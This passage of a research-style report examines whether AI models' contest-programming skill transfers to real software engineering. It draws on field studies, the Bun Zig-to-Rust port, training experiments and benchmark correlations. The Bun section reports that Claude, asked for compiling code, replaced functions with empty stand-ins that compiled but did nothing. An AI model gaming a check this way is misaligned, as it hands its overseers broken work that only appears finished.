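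| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor A while the further work stays fixed, the next stage grows by

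[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace the further work. The team estimated σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 26%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than about 26%, because somebody still has to review the code and put it together.

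This is a plausible account of a human bottleneck, but the team fitted σ to the same falling gains that it uses the model to explain. The study also wasn't randomised, so developers may have adopted a tool just as they started an intensive project, although checks on earlier activity and on the adoption of non-AI tools found no such bias.

Demirer and colleagues then examined the use of new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. A growing share of new apps never attracted even a modest number of users. The data can't show whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't yet discovered them, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

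### Eleven days to port Bun

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Rust can prevent many of the memory errors that had been common in Bun. Sumner thinks the work would have taken a small team of engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he had an interest in the result.

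He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. For each change, one instance wrote the code, two looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days. The translated code did not work yet, and most of the remaining time went into fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

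The old program and its tests made this enormous job much more like a contest problem. Sumner wanted the same behaviour in another language, so the Zig code served as an almost complete specification. Bun's tests, which contain about a million assertions (individual checks), are written in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without changes. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full automatic run.

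The tests weren't enough to judge the work, however. Sumner monitored it for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when it went wrong. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the job. The AI reviewers also caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. Unlike a contest program, the result had to work for real users after it passed the tests.

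Early signs from those users are good. Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it was in use. As of 19 July, Bun's other users could still get the port only as a test build. A month without obvious trouble doesn't show how easily people will maintain the new code.

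Sumner had 11 days, dozens of parallel agents and years of knowledge about the program. SWE-Marathon's agents usually failed at comparable jobs, but they had far less time and nobody to correct the process.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues provide the best evidence that gains shrink on the way to users, because they measured several stages with the same method. Comparing separate studies is less reliable. METR's first trial used early-2025 models on mature projects, while He and colleagues studied a company with later models, unlimited access and many new repositories. Those differences could explain much of why METR found a slowdown and He and colleagues found a doubling.

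Some of the shrinkage comes from the measures themselves. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing, so counting lines can exaggerate its contribution. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, but only if each line was as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree. Counting releases can understate AI's contribution, since a project that ships monthly can put twice as much into each release without raising the count.

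Organisations also limit the gains, as the shortage of reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study shows. Flat app use is weak evidence about the models' capability, because apps written by a thousand extra human programmers would also have to compete for the same users' time.

Reviewers are a bottleneck partly because so many of the models' patches pass the tests but still need work. More reliable code would therefore ease the shortage of reviewers even if a company hired nobody. To separate this cause from organisational ones, researchers would need several years of records on defects and outages from companies that had cut back human review. If quality held up, much of the old review was unnecessary, and the bottleneck was mostly organisational.

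Bun's port avoided much of this bottleneck because its tests, which contain a million assertions, could check much of what reviewers would otherwise have to check. Few codebases have tests that extensive.

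## Training experiments that test transfer

Field studies measure how much a model helps at work, but they can't show which part of its training made it helpful. To find out whether contest practice makes a model better at software engineering, researchers need to test it on repository tasks before and after training it on contest problems. Very few have published such an experiment. In the closest one, contest training raised the repository score by about half a point on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

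### Joint gains in OpenAI's models

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports results on Codeforces and on SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed set of 500 repository fixes. Each new model did better than the last on both.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Gain in rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – | – |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 450 | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 | 8.6 points |
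| o3, an early version | 2724 | 1,051 | 22.8 points |

Every 100 points of contest rating came with about two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (1.8, 2.1 and 2.2 for the three steps from one model to the next). On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects that use web frameworks such as React and Django, o1-preview's pass@1 was about ten percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and o1 added another three to reach 63.9%. OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with real software tasks as well as with contests.

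That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that contest training caused the repository gains. OpenAI used more reinforcement learning for each model than for the one before, and the paper doesn't list the tasks in that training. If it included software tasks, both scores could have risen without any transfer from contests to repository work.

The test conditions may have changed too. OpenAI ran o1-preview inside Agentless, a fixed procedure for locating and repairing faulty code, because the model had not been trained to run code or edit files. The paper names no harness for o3. If o3 could run code or edit files, that may account for some of its 22.8 points.

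OpenAI had the models for a better test, because the model behind o1-ioi was o1 with extra contest training. Comparing the two on SWE-bench would have come close to isolating the effect of that training, but the software results cover only the four models in the table.

### Nemotron-Cascade, one subject at a time

A team at NVIDIA published a comparison of this kind in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), although their aim was to show that a model can learn several subjects one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models of 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning in five stages and tested the models after each stage.

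The first stage rewarded answers that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored highly. The next stages covered instruction following, mathematics, contest programming and software repair. In the contest stage, the models trained on about 9,800 problems and received a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. In the software stage, they received an issue and the relevant files and wrote a patch. Running each project's tests would have been slow, so another language model judged whether the patch did the same thing as the human fix. The reward was the probability it assigned to "yes".

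The team measured contest skill with LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 problems from AtCoder and the programming practice site LeetCode. The table shows how many percentage points each stage added for three models: an 8B model that always reasons before answering, an 8B model that can also answer without reasoning first, and a 14B model that always reasons.

| Stage | LiveCodeBench v6 | Average | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
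|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 10.6, 10.5, 9.2 | 10.1 | 3.1, 2.1, 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Instruction following | −1.4, −0.5, 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9, 0.1, −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | 2.2, 0.7, −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1, 2.3, 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Contest programming | 2.9, 4.1, 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.8, 1.0, −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Software repair | 0.4, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.1 | 5.2, 5.6, 3.5 | 4.8 |

A simple measure of transfer is the gain on the untrained task divided by the gain on the trained one. For the contest stage, this ratio is 0.28 (0.8/2.9) for the first model, 0.24 for the second and −0.04 for the third. Dividing the average gains gives 0.18 points on repository tasks for each point gained on contest problems. In the opposite direction, the ratio is −0.01, effectively zero.

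These ratios are only rough, because a point on one benchmark doesn't represent the same improvement as a point on the other. Comparing two stages on the same benchmark avoids this problem. On SWE-bench Verified, contest training added about 12% as much as software training did. The second model improved by 11.1 points over all five stages, with 5.6 points coming from the software stage and 1.0 from the contest stage.

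### How much of the difference is chance

Half a point on a 500-task benchmark is less than three tasks. For one run in which a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.33 × 0.67/500) ≈ 0.021

or about two points. None of the three repository gains from contest training comes close to that.

However, this figure is somewhat too pessimistic here. Wang and colleagues averaged four runs and tested the models on the same 500 tasks before and after each stage, so an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks would affect both scores alike. Luck on individual attempts still matters, but with 2,000 attempts it adds an error of at most about 1.05 points to each score, 1.5 points to the difference between two scores, and 0.9 points to the average of three such differences.

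The contest stage's average gain of 0.6 is still smaller than this error. Within two standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about one point to a gain of more than two. Dividing this range by the contest gain of 3.1 gives a transfer ratio between roughly −0.4 and 0.7. The experiment provides no good evidence of transfer from contests to repositories, but it does not rule out a fair amount.

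The direct effects are much clearer. In all three models, contest training improved contest scores and software training improved repository scores by more than two standard errors. The evidence that software repair training does not transfer to contests is also stronger, because LiveCodeBench scores average eight attempts per problem. A contest gain of more than about 1.2 points is unlikely, even though the same training raised the repository score by 4.8.

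Mathematics and contest training together raised SWE-bench Verified scores by an average of 1.8 points, about twice the standard error. This is modest evidence that practice in reasoning helps a little with software repair. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from the mathematics stage, although the difference between the two stages could easily be due to chance. If writing code made contests especially good preparation for engineering, we would expect the contest stage to have raised scores more than the mathematics stage did.

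In the first stage, contest and repository scores rose together even though the models had practised neither kind of task. Wang and colleagues removed all mathematics and contest problems from this stage, yet it raised the LiveCodeBench score by about ten points, three times as much as contest training later did. It also raised SWE-bench Verified by about three points. The team attributes the gains to the models becoming less wordy and repetitive, which helped them reason better within a limited length. Someone who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that contest skill had transferred to repositories.

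### What the NVIDIA experiment leaves out

These models are far smaller than the ones that win contests, and larger models may transfer skills better. Before reinforcement learning, the team had also fine-tuned them on more than two million worked solutions to programming problems and 127,000 examples of code repair. The contest stage therefore shows only what extra contest practice does for a model that already knows something about both kinds of task.

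The repair procedure is a more serious limitation. In the version of Agentless that the team used, a program prompts the model to identify files that look faulty, then to write a patch. When the system generates several patches, it can run the project's existing tests, have the model write new ones, and select a patch by a fixed rule. The procedure gives the model no control over what to investigate next or whether to check its work again. If contest training had made the model more persistent or more careful about testing, little of that improvement would have affected its score.

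### Training on repositories and testing elsewhere

In an experiment at Meta, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) found much wider benefits from repository training. In *SWE-RL*, they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with reinforcement learning only on GitHub issues, excluding every repository that SWE-bench uses. The model was given an issue and some code, including files that didn't need changing, and wrote a patch. Its reward was the textual similarity between that patch and the one the project had merged, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format.

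This reward is crude. In the Astropy example, a patch that replaced the number 1 with the correct variable would have scored close to 1, while an equally correct patch that reorganised the function would have scored much less. The trained model still solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. This isn't its single-try success rate, because the system wrote 500 patches for each issue and submitted the one it ranked highest.

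The model also improved on five kinds of task outside its training: writing short functions, using code libraries, reasoning about what code does, mathematics and general language understanding. Wei and colleagues trained a second model from the same starting point, using supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that included examples built from the same pull requests. On average, the second model got worse at these tasks.

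The models' starting points may explain why repository training helped so widely at Meta but so little at NVIDIA. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was not a reasoning model. During training, Wei and colleagues saw it begin to question its first assumptions, compare several approaches and break problems into parts, and it did the same on mathematics problems. A model might pick up these habits from almost any task with a usable reward and then apply them widely. NVIDIA's models had already learned to reason at length when their software stage began, so they had fewer of these habits left to learn.

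Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why mathematics training improved coding less than in their previous work. They attribute the difference largely to the stronger reasoning of their new starting models. If this is right, the broad gains from a model's first reasoning training are a poor guide to what more contest practice will do for a model that already reasons well. The short functions in Meta's tests are also much easier than most contest problems, so *SWE-RL* doesn't establish that training on repository work makes models better at contests.

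In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer between much more closely related tasks. The team, mostly from JetBrains Research, tested public models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues. In SWE-bench Verified, 46% of the tasks come from Django, so a model that had improved at repository work in general should also be better at other tasks in Django's code.

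The team devised three such tasks. In the first, the model writes the missing body of a function from its description. In the second, it receives the first half of a function and writes the rest. In the third, it uses an error report to find and repair a broken function. Django's tests check the results. Shibaev and colleagues found that issue training brought little or no improvement on these tasks or on LiveCodeBench. They also fine-tuned models on each task separately, and the gains didn't carry over to the other two or to LiveCodeBench.

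These tests may have missed some of what the public models had learned, because those models had been trained to work as agents that take many steps and can run code, while the Django tasks allowed one reply and no tools. This matters less for the team's own models, which were trained and tested in the same format. If training a model to complete Django functions doesn't help it write Django functions, there is little reason to assume that training it on contest problems will.

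Supervised fine-tuning transferred poorly in both studies. Mehta and colleagues cite a similar result for mathematics, where reinforcement learning transferred to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. The training method may therefore matter as much as the task.

### Surge AI's 1,700 engineering tasks

Mehta and colleagues applied only reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7 Code, in the same project that produced their account of failures on long repository tasks. Their employer, Surge AI, sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Surge's experts wrote 1,000 tasks that require changing an existing repository and 700 that require producing a finished piece of work from the command line.

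The reward gave partial credit but punished damage. A patch that met three of twelve requested checks earned 0.25. One that met all twelve and broke a single test of existing behaviour earned nothing. Partial credit is useful because this kind of training learns from differences between attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability q. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight receive the same score with probability

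q^8 + (1 − q)^8

For q = 0.05, this is about 66%, so the model would learn nothing from two-thirds of such tasks. With partial credit, it can still learn that one failed attempt was better than another.

| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
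| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but the team found that a pooled gain this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, counting the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench once. Four of the benchmarks appeared after Surge AI had collected its tasks, so it can't have copied the tasks from them. On SWE-Marathon, where the jobs are far longer than anything in the training, the model completed one of 20 before training and five after.

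Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the knowledge it needed. On newly solved tasks, the trained model kept track of every stated requirement and based its tests on the request, whereas the original model had tended to test only what it had built. In one SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a decompressor with no existing program to compare against. It first wrote a compressor, then checked that the decompressor could recover the original files, although its training had included no task about compression. The median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98.

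This is good evidence of transfer within software engineering, from shorter jobs to longer ones and from one harness to another. It is only indirect evidence about contests, because the team didn't test the model on contest problems. The team trained the model once. It drew its examples of better habits mainly from tasks where the training had worked, so they don't show how common those habits became.

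### Office work and code

An earlier Surge AI experiment found transfer from training that involved no software engineering. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks. These involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web searches, and a successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Tasks in that benchmark may take a professional hours or days, according to Deng and Da (2025) in *SWE-Bench Pro*.

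The rise amounts to about 42 of the 731 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, gains and losses among those 112 tasks would typically have differed by about √112, or 11. A difference of 42 is hard to attribute to luck in the test. But the team did only one training run, and a second might have produced a better or worse model.

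Ritchie and colleagues found similar changes in office and software work. In an office task, the original model listed 44 books after reading part of a library catalogue spreadsheet and never checked whether it had read the whole file. The trained model compared two views of the file before relying on it. In a software task that involved reorganising part of a web application, the original model stopped after checking the new functions, while the trained model also searched for code that still used the old ones and updated it. Across all the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the trained model ran a standard test program in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% for the original, and its patches added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

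Learning to check one's work is a plausible explanation for the gain, but there are others. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, explain that the office tasks included some command-line work, which coding agents also do. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, and it may have learned that model's general way of working. The reward also gave weak attempts up to 0.40 for using tools and finishing normally, so the trained model may simply have stopped early less often. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was smaller, at 2.8 points.

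The gains in repository performance, 5.8 points from training on office work and 0.6 from contest practice, are not directly comparable. The office-trained model was much larger, belonged to a later generation of Qwen models and was tested on a different benchmark. It also worked as an agent and could decide when to run tests, a choice NVIDIA's models did not have.

Contest training might teach some of the same habits, since a contestant who doesn't check a program on awkward inputs often loses points. OpenAI's o3 learned from such training to test fast programs against slow ones. An agent with that habit might also check its repository patches more carefully, but the NVIDIA experiment could hardly have detected this, because a fixed procedure determined when the agent ran tests.

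## Correlations across models and among human programmers

Few training experiments have tested whether contest practice helps with engineering, but many published scores can show whether the models that do best at contests also do best on repository tasks. If so, either result can be used to predict the other, whatever the reason for the correlation. Employers face much the same question about job applicants who list contest medals.

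### How benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI compared the order in which 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks give the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models take both tests. The model in third place on one benchmark comes first on the other, which pushes the top two down a place each, and the last two stay where they were. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

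The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics benchmark therefore typically predicts how models rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as a second coding benchmark would. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

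Other researchers look for a common factor, a single number for each model that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in all its scores. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the best such number accounts for a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of ten benchmarks has the same correlation r, the largest factor accounts for 73% of the variation when r is 0.7 and 10% when r is zero. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. The share was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which had to estimate many missing benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) needed two factors to account for more than 90% of the variation, and its method predicted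 missing scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23 in Epoch AI's common factor, within the range of the other main weights (0.19 to 0.30). But none of the dozen benchmarks with the largest weights is devoted to programming contests, so this analysis is only indirect evidence about contest results.

After removing the common factor, Epoch AI also found a second, much weaker factor. It separated models good at agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude, which explains the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was at the other end. The factor was only borderline significant, but we would expect such a difference if solving hard, fully stated problems and carrying out long practical jobs were partly separate skills.

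### What a shared factor does and doesn't prove

A common factor summarizes correlations, and several causes could produce the same factor. Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Contest and repository scores could then rise together without any transfer, as may have happened with OpenAI's models. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

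People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This correlation is well established, but psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a single mental capacity causes it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the correlation from that causal claim.

Correlations among models have another weakness, because developers build each generation to improve on the last. For example, two older models might score 10 and 20 on a contest benchmark and 20 and 10 on a repository benchmark, while two newer ones score 80 and 90 on the first and 90 and 80 on the second. The correlation across all four is 0.96, but within each generation, the model with the higher contest score has the lower repository score. A high correlation over several years can therefore hide opposite rankings among the models that a buyer would compare.

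The common factor may have weakened as models began to specialise. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for 25%. The first group had eight models and the second only four, so this is weak evidence at most.

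Correlations can also be low within programming. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages on six kinds of coding task. The rank correlation between recognising patterns in code and understanding its purpose was 0.74, while the correlation between understanding code's purpose and using software libraries correctly was 0.16. The 54 results aren't independent, since each model contributes six, but they are a reason to doubt that "coding" is one skill.

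The same doubt applies to "software engineering". *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that developers had used for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the eight with enough information, only two had an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure, and seven reported pass rates. The paper argues that a pass rate on implementation tasks doesn't establish an ability to understand requirements, design systems, or review or maintain code. No one has shown that these benchmarks measure one common ability, and the team plans to test whether they do.

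A good test of whether contest skill is separate from repository skill would compare models of about the same age, run in the same harness, on several contest benchmarks and several repository benchmarks. If contest scores predicted other contest scores much better than they predicted repository scores, the two skills would be at least partly distinct. A repository score depends on both the model and the harness, or scaffold, so *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates their contributions separately.

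### Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Qwen3.5

Comparing similar models directly is more informative about contests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The model scored just above the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IOI problems. The table compares it with a Qwen model of similar size and a larger NVIDIA model.

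| Benchmark | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Nemotron-3-Super | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, out of 600 | 439.28 | – | 348.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.2% | 78.7% | 74.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium problems | 27.6% | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.1% | 31.0% | 40.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 76.1% | 79.2% | 84.2% |

The models' ranking on contest problems is the reverse of their ranking on software tasks. The 19-point difference between Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Qwen3.5 on SWE-bench Verified is about six times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. Test conditions might explain some of it, because NVIDIA appears to have run some of the Qwen tests itself, including the IOI, and to have taken other scores from Qwen's developers, who may have used a different harness. Faulty tasks in SWE-bench also add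 some noise, but the gap on Terminal-Bench is about the same size.

These results show that the better contest model is not always the better engineering model. They also rule out the strict version of the "deep" world, in which a developer can only raise one general ability. Yang and colleagues attribute their model's weakness to less knowledge from its initial training and too little reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. The science scores are consistent with the first explanation.

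The comparison doesn't show that contest practice is useless or harmful for engineering. Nemotron-3-Nano, an earlier NVIDIA model built from the same initial training, scored 68.3% on LiveCodeBench v6 and 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 does better on both. But Yang and colleagues also trained the newer model on software engineering, so we can't tell how much of its SWE-bench gain, if any, came from contest problems.

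Adding Nemotron-3-Nano to the comparison changes the rank correlation between LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified from −1 to 0.2, because it comes last on both. A few well-chosen models are enough to disprove a universal rule, but not to estimate reliably how the two benchmarks usually correlate.

### Norvig's remark about contest winners

Discussions of human contest skill often cite a remark by Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berkson's paradox*, 2015). Norvig was describing Google's use of machine learning in its hiring. He suggested that contest winners were used to working fast, while the job rewarded people who worked slowly and made sure things were right. The remark spread in April 2015 through blog posts such as *Being good at programming competitions* (2015),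 which described his talk "How Computers Learn".

In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017), a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, traces the remark to a study from the mid-2000s. According to him, a team built a model to predict employees' performance from a list of their features, and contest participation received a negative weight. The winner of a major tournament got the same label as someone who had done badly in an ICPC regional round, so the study didn't measure contest skill.

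The negative weight is also hard to interpret on its own. Furrow illustrates this with a system he once worked on that predicted clicks on advertisements. Such a model might lower its estimate by 10% when the user and the advertiser are both in Germany, but raise it by 20% when a user in Germany sees an advertisement containing a German word. The two features usually occur together, so anyone who looked only at the first would wrongly conclude that Germans avoid German advertisers. Furrow adds that senior engineers attacked the study and Google soon ended the project, though he calls this hearsay.

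Norvig later withdrew the finding in an online comment. He wrote that the correlation had been real in a small early data set but went away with more data. He concluded that anyone who gathers data on many rare events will find some accidental correlations and can make up a story about them. If a team tests 100 features that have no effect, about five will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance.

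### How hiring can reverse a correlation

Even if the correlation had held up, it would have described only the people Google hired. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Half have contest skill, half have engineering skill, and the two are independent, so 100 people have both skills, 100 have only contest skill, 100 have only engineering skill and 100 have neither. The company hires everyone who has at least one of the skills.

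Among all applicants, 50% are good engineers, whether or not they have contest skill. Among the 300 people hired, 50% of those with contest skill are good engineers, compared with 100% of those without it, who could only be hired for their engineering. The correlation between the two skills is −0.5 among those hired. An analyst who studied only employees would find that contest skill predicts worse engineering, although neither skill affects the other.

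This effect, known as Berkson's paradox, also occurs when skills are scored on a scale rather than as yes/no. *Berkson's paradox* gives the example of a university that scores students from 0 to 100 on contests and on jobs, and admits those whose scores total at least 150. A student who scores 55 on contests needs at least 95 on jobs to get in, while one who scores 95 on contests needs only 55 on jobs.

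Selection can even reverse a correlation that is positive among applicants. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively* (2015) simulated a company hiring from applicants whose contest skill and job performance were slightly correlated. The correlation among those hired stayed positive, at almost 0.2, when the company chose the people who would perform best, but became negative when it gave contest skill too much weight. Furrow thinks Google gave contest skill too much weight in the early 2000s. Google took him on as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result.

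Norvig had already reported a similar oddity in a 2009 interview with Peter Seibel, which *Interviewing* (2010) reproduces. He said that one of the best signs that a new employee would succeed was getting the worst possible score from one interviewer. Seibel first pointed out that such a candidate must have done well enough on something else.

A milder form of selection may affect which AI models we know about. Developers are more likely to publicise a small model that wins a gold medal but is mediocre at repairs than one that is mediocre at everything. Contrasts as striking as Nemotron-Cascade 2's may therefore be more common among published models than among all the models that developers train.

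### Contest ratings and careers

There is little direct evidence on how contest participants perform as engineers. *From Code to Career* (Akib, Muhammed and colleagues, 2025) matched the Codeforces records of 625 users with public information about their job status. It grouped users into four levels, from "needs further practice" to "ready for top tech companies", and users at higher levels tended to have higher ratings. A model using ratings, problems solved and other activity data put 88.8% of test users in the right level, compared with about 53% for always guessing the most common level.

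This evidence is about who gets hired and doesn't show how well they do the job. Technical interviews often use the same kinds of algorithmic problems as contests, so contest practice could help someone get hired without making them a better engineer. The study also didn't compare users with programmers who never enter contests.

Measuring performance on the job is difficult too. Berndt and colleagues cite earlier research that defined a programmer's productivity as the share of acceptance checks their code passed in a fixed two-hour task. Contest participants would probably do well on that measure because the task is so similar to a contest.

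Even if contest skill and engineering skill are positively correlated in the general population, contest winners will rarely be the very best engineers. *Why the tails come apart* illustrates this with baseball pitches. The pitch that leaves the hand fastest is usually not the fastest across the plate, even though the two speeds are closely related. For two bell-shaped skills with correlation r, someone who is z standard deviations above average on one will be, on average, r × z above average on the other. With r = 0.5, a contestant four standard deviations above average, or about one person in 30,000, would on average be two above as an engineer, which is still very good but much less exceptional, at about one in 44.

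### Chess lessons and other abilities

Chess offers better evidence on whether practicing one skill improves others, because researchers have assigned children to chess lessons and compared them with other children. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests, and that stronger players tend to score higher. But this correlation may exist because people with higher ability are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

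Experiments on chess lessons look encouraging at first. *Your move* reports that Sala and Gobet's analysis covered 24 studies, with 2,788 children who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. The analysis found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, which means an average child in the chess group would outscore about 63% of the comparison group. The benefit was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for literacy.

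Most of these studies, however, compared chess lessons with no special activity. Children may improve because they expect to, or because something new is exciting. An active control group, which gets another new activity, helps rule this out. Only one chess study had such a group, and it found an effect of 0.10. The same pattern appears in the much larger data on music lessons, where the benefit fell from 0.25 with passive controls to 0.03 with active ones. For working memory exercises, the benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.05, although the exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by more than 0.4.

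Sala and Gobet conclude that transfer between loosely related fields is rare. They favour an old theory that transfer depends on how many elements two activities share. Much of a chess master's skill is the ability to recognise tens of thousands of configurations of pieces, which does not help with algebra.

By this theory, contest programming should help with engineering more than chess helps with mathematics, because contestants and engineers both write and debug code. Furrow says contests gave him practice in many simple things that programmers do all the time at work. By the same theory, contests should help little with skills they leave out, such as working out what a customer wants. The chess research is therefore a reason not to infer the effects of practice from the abilities of those who practise, but we can't use it to estimate how much contest practice helps.

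Experiments that train models can also use an active control. A fair test compares contest training with the same amount of other training. The mathematics stage in NVIDIA's earlier experiment allowed a similar comparison.

### Why results for people may not apply to models

People and models can get the same score for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models a memory game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. The 11 human participants mainly had trouble remembering earlier moves, and scored almost perfectly when they could see them. Models always had the full list of moves, yet several scored near zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with text that contained no new information. Across the study's tests, only two of the ten models did poorly under roughly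 the same conditions as people. A test that predicts another ability in people may therefore fail to predict it in models.

A student who spends ten years on contests has less time to work on large projects, which could produce a trade-off between the two skills. But a developer can train a model on both and copy the result as often as needed. Models might also transfer skills more widely than schoolchildren do, since training can change every parameter. The chess studies give no reason to expect this, but they don't rule it out.

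The most practical difference between human programmers and models is in abilities that contests never test. Employers can usually assume that a person, medallist or not, can follow a long email discussion, remember what the team decided last week and ask a colleague what a vague request means, but somebody has to check a model for each of these abilities separately.

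## Whether a closed task confines the capability that solves it

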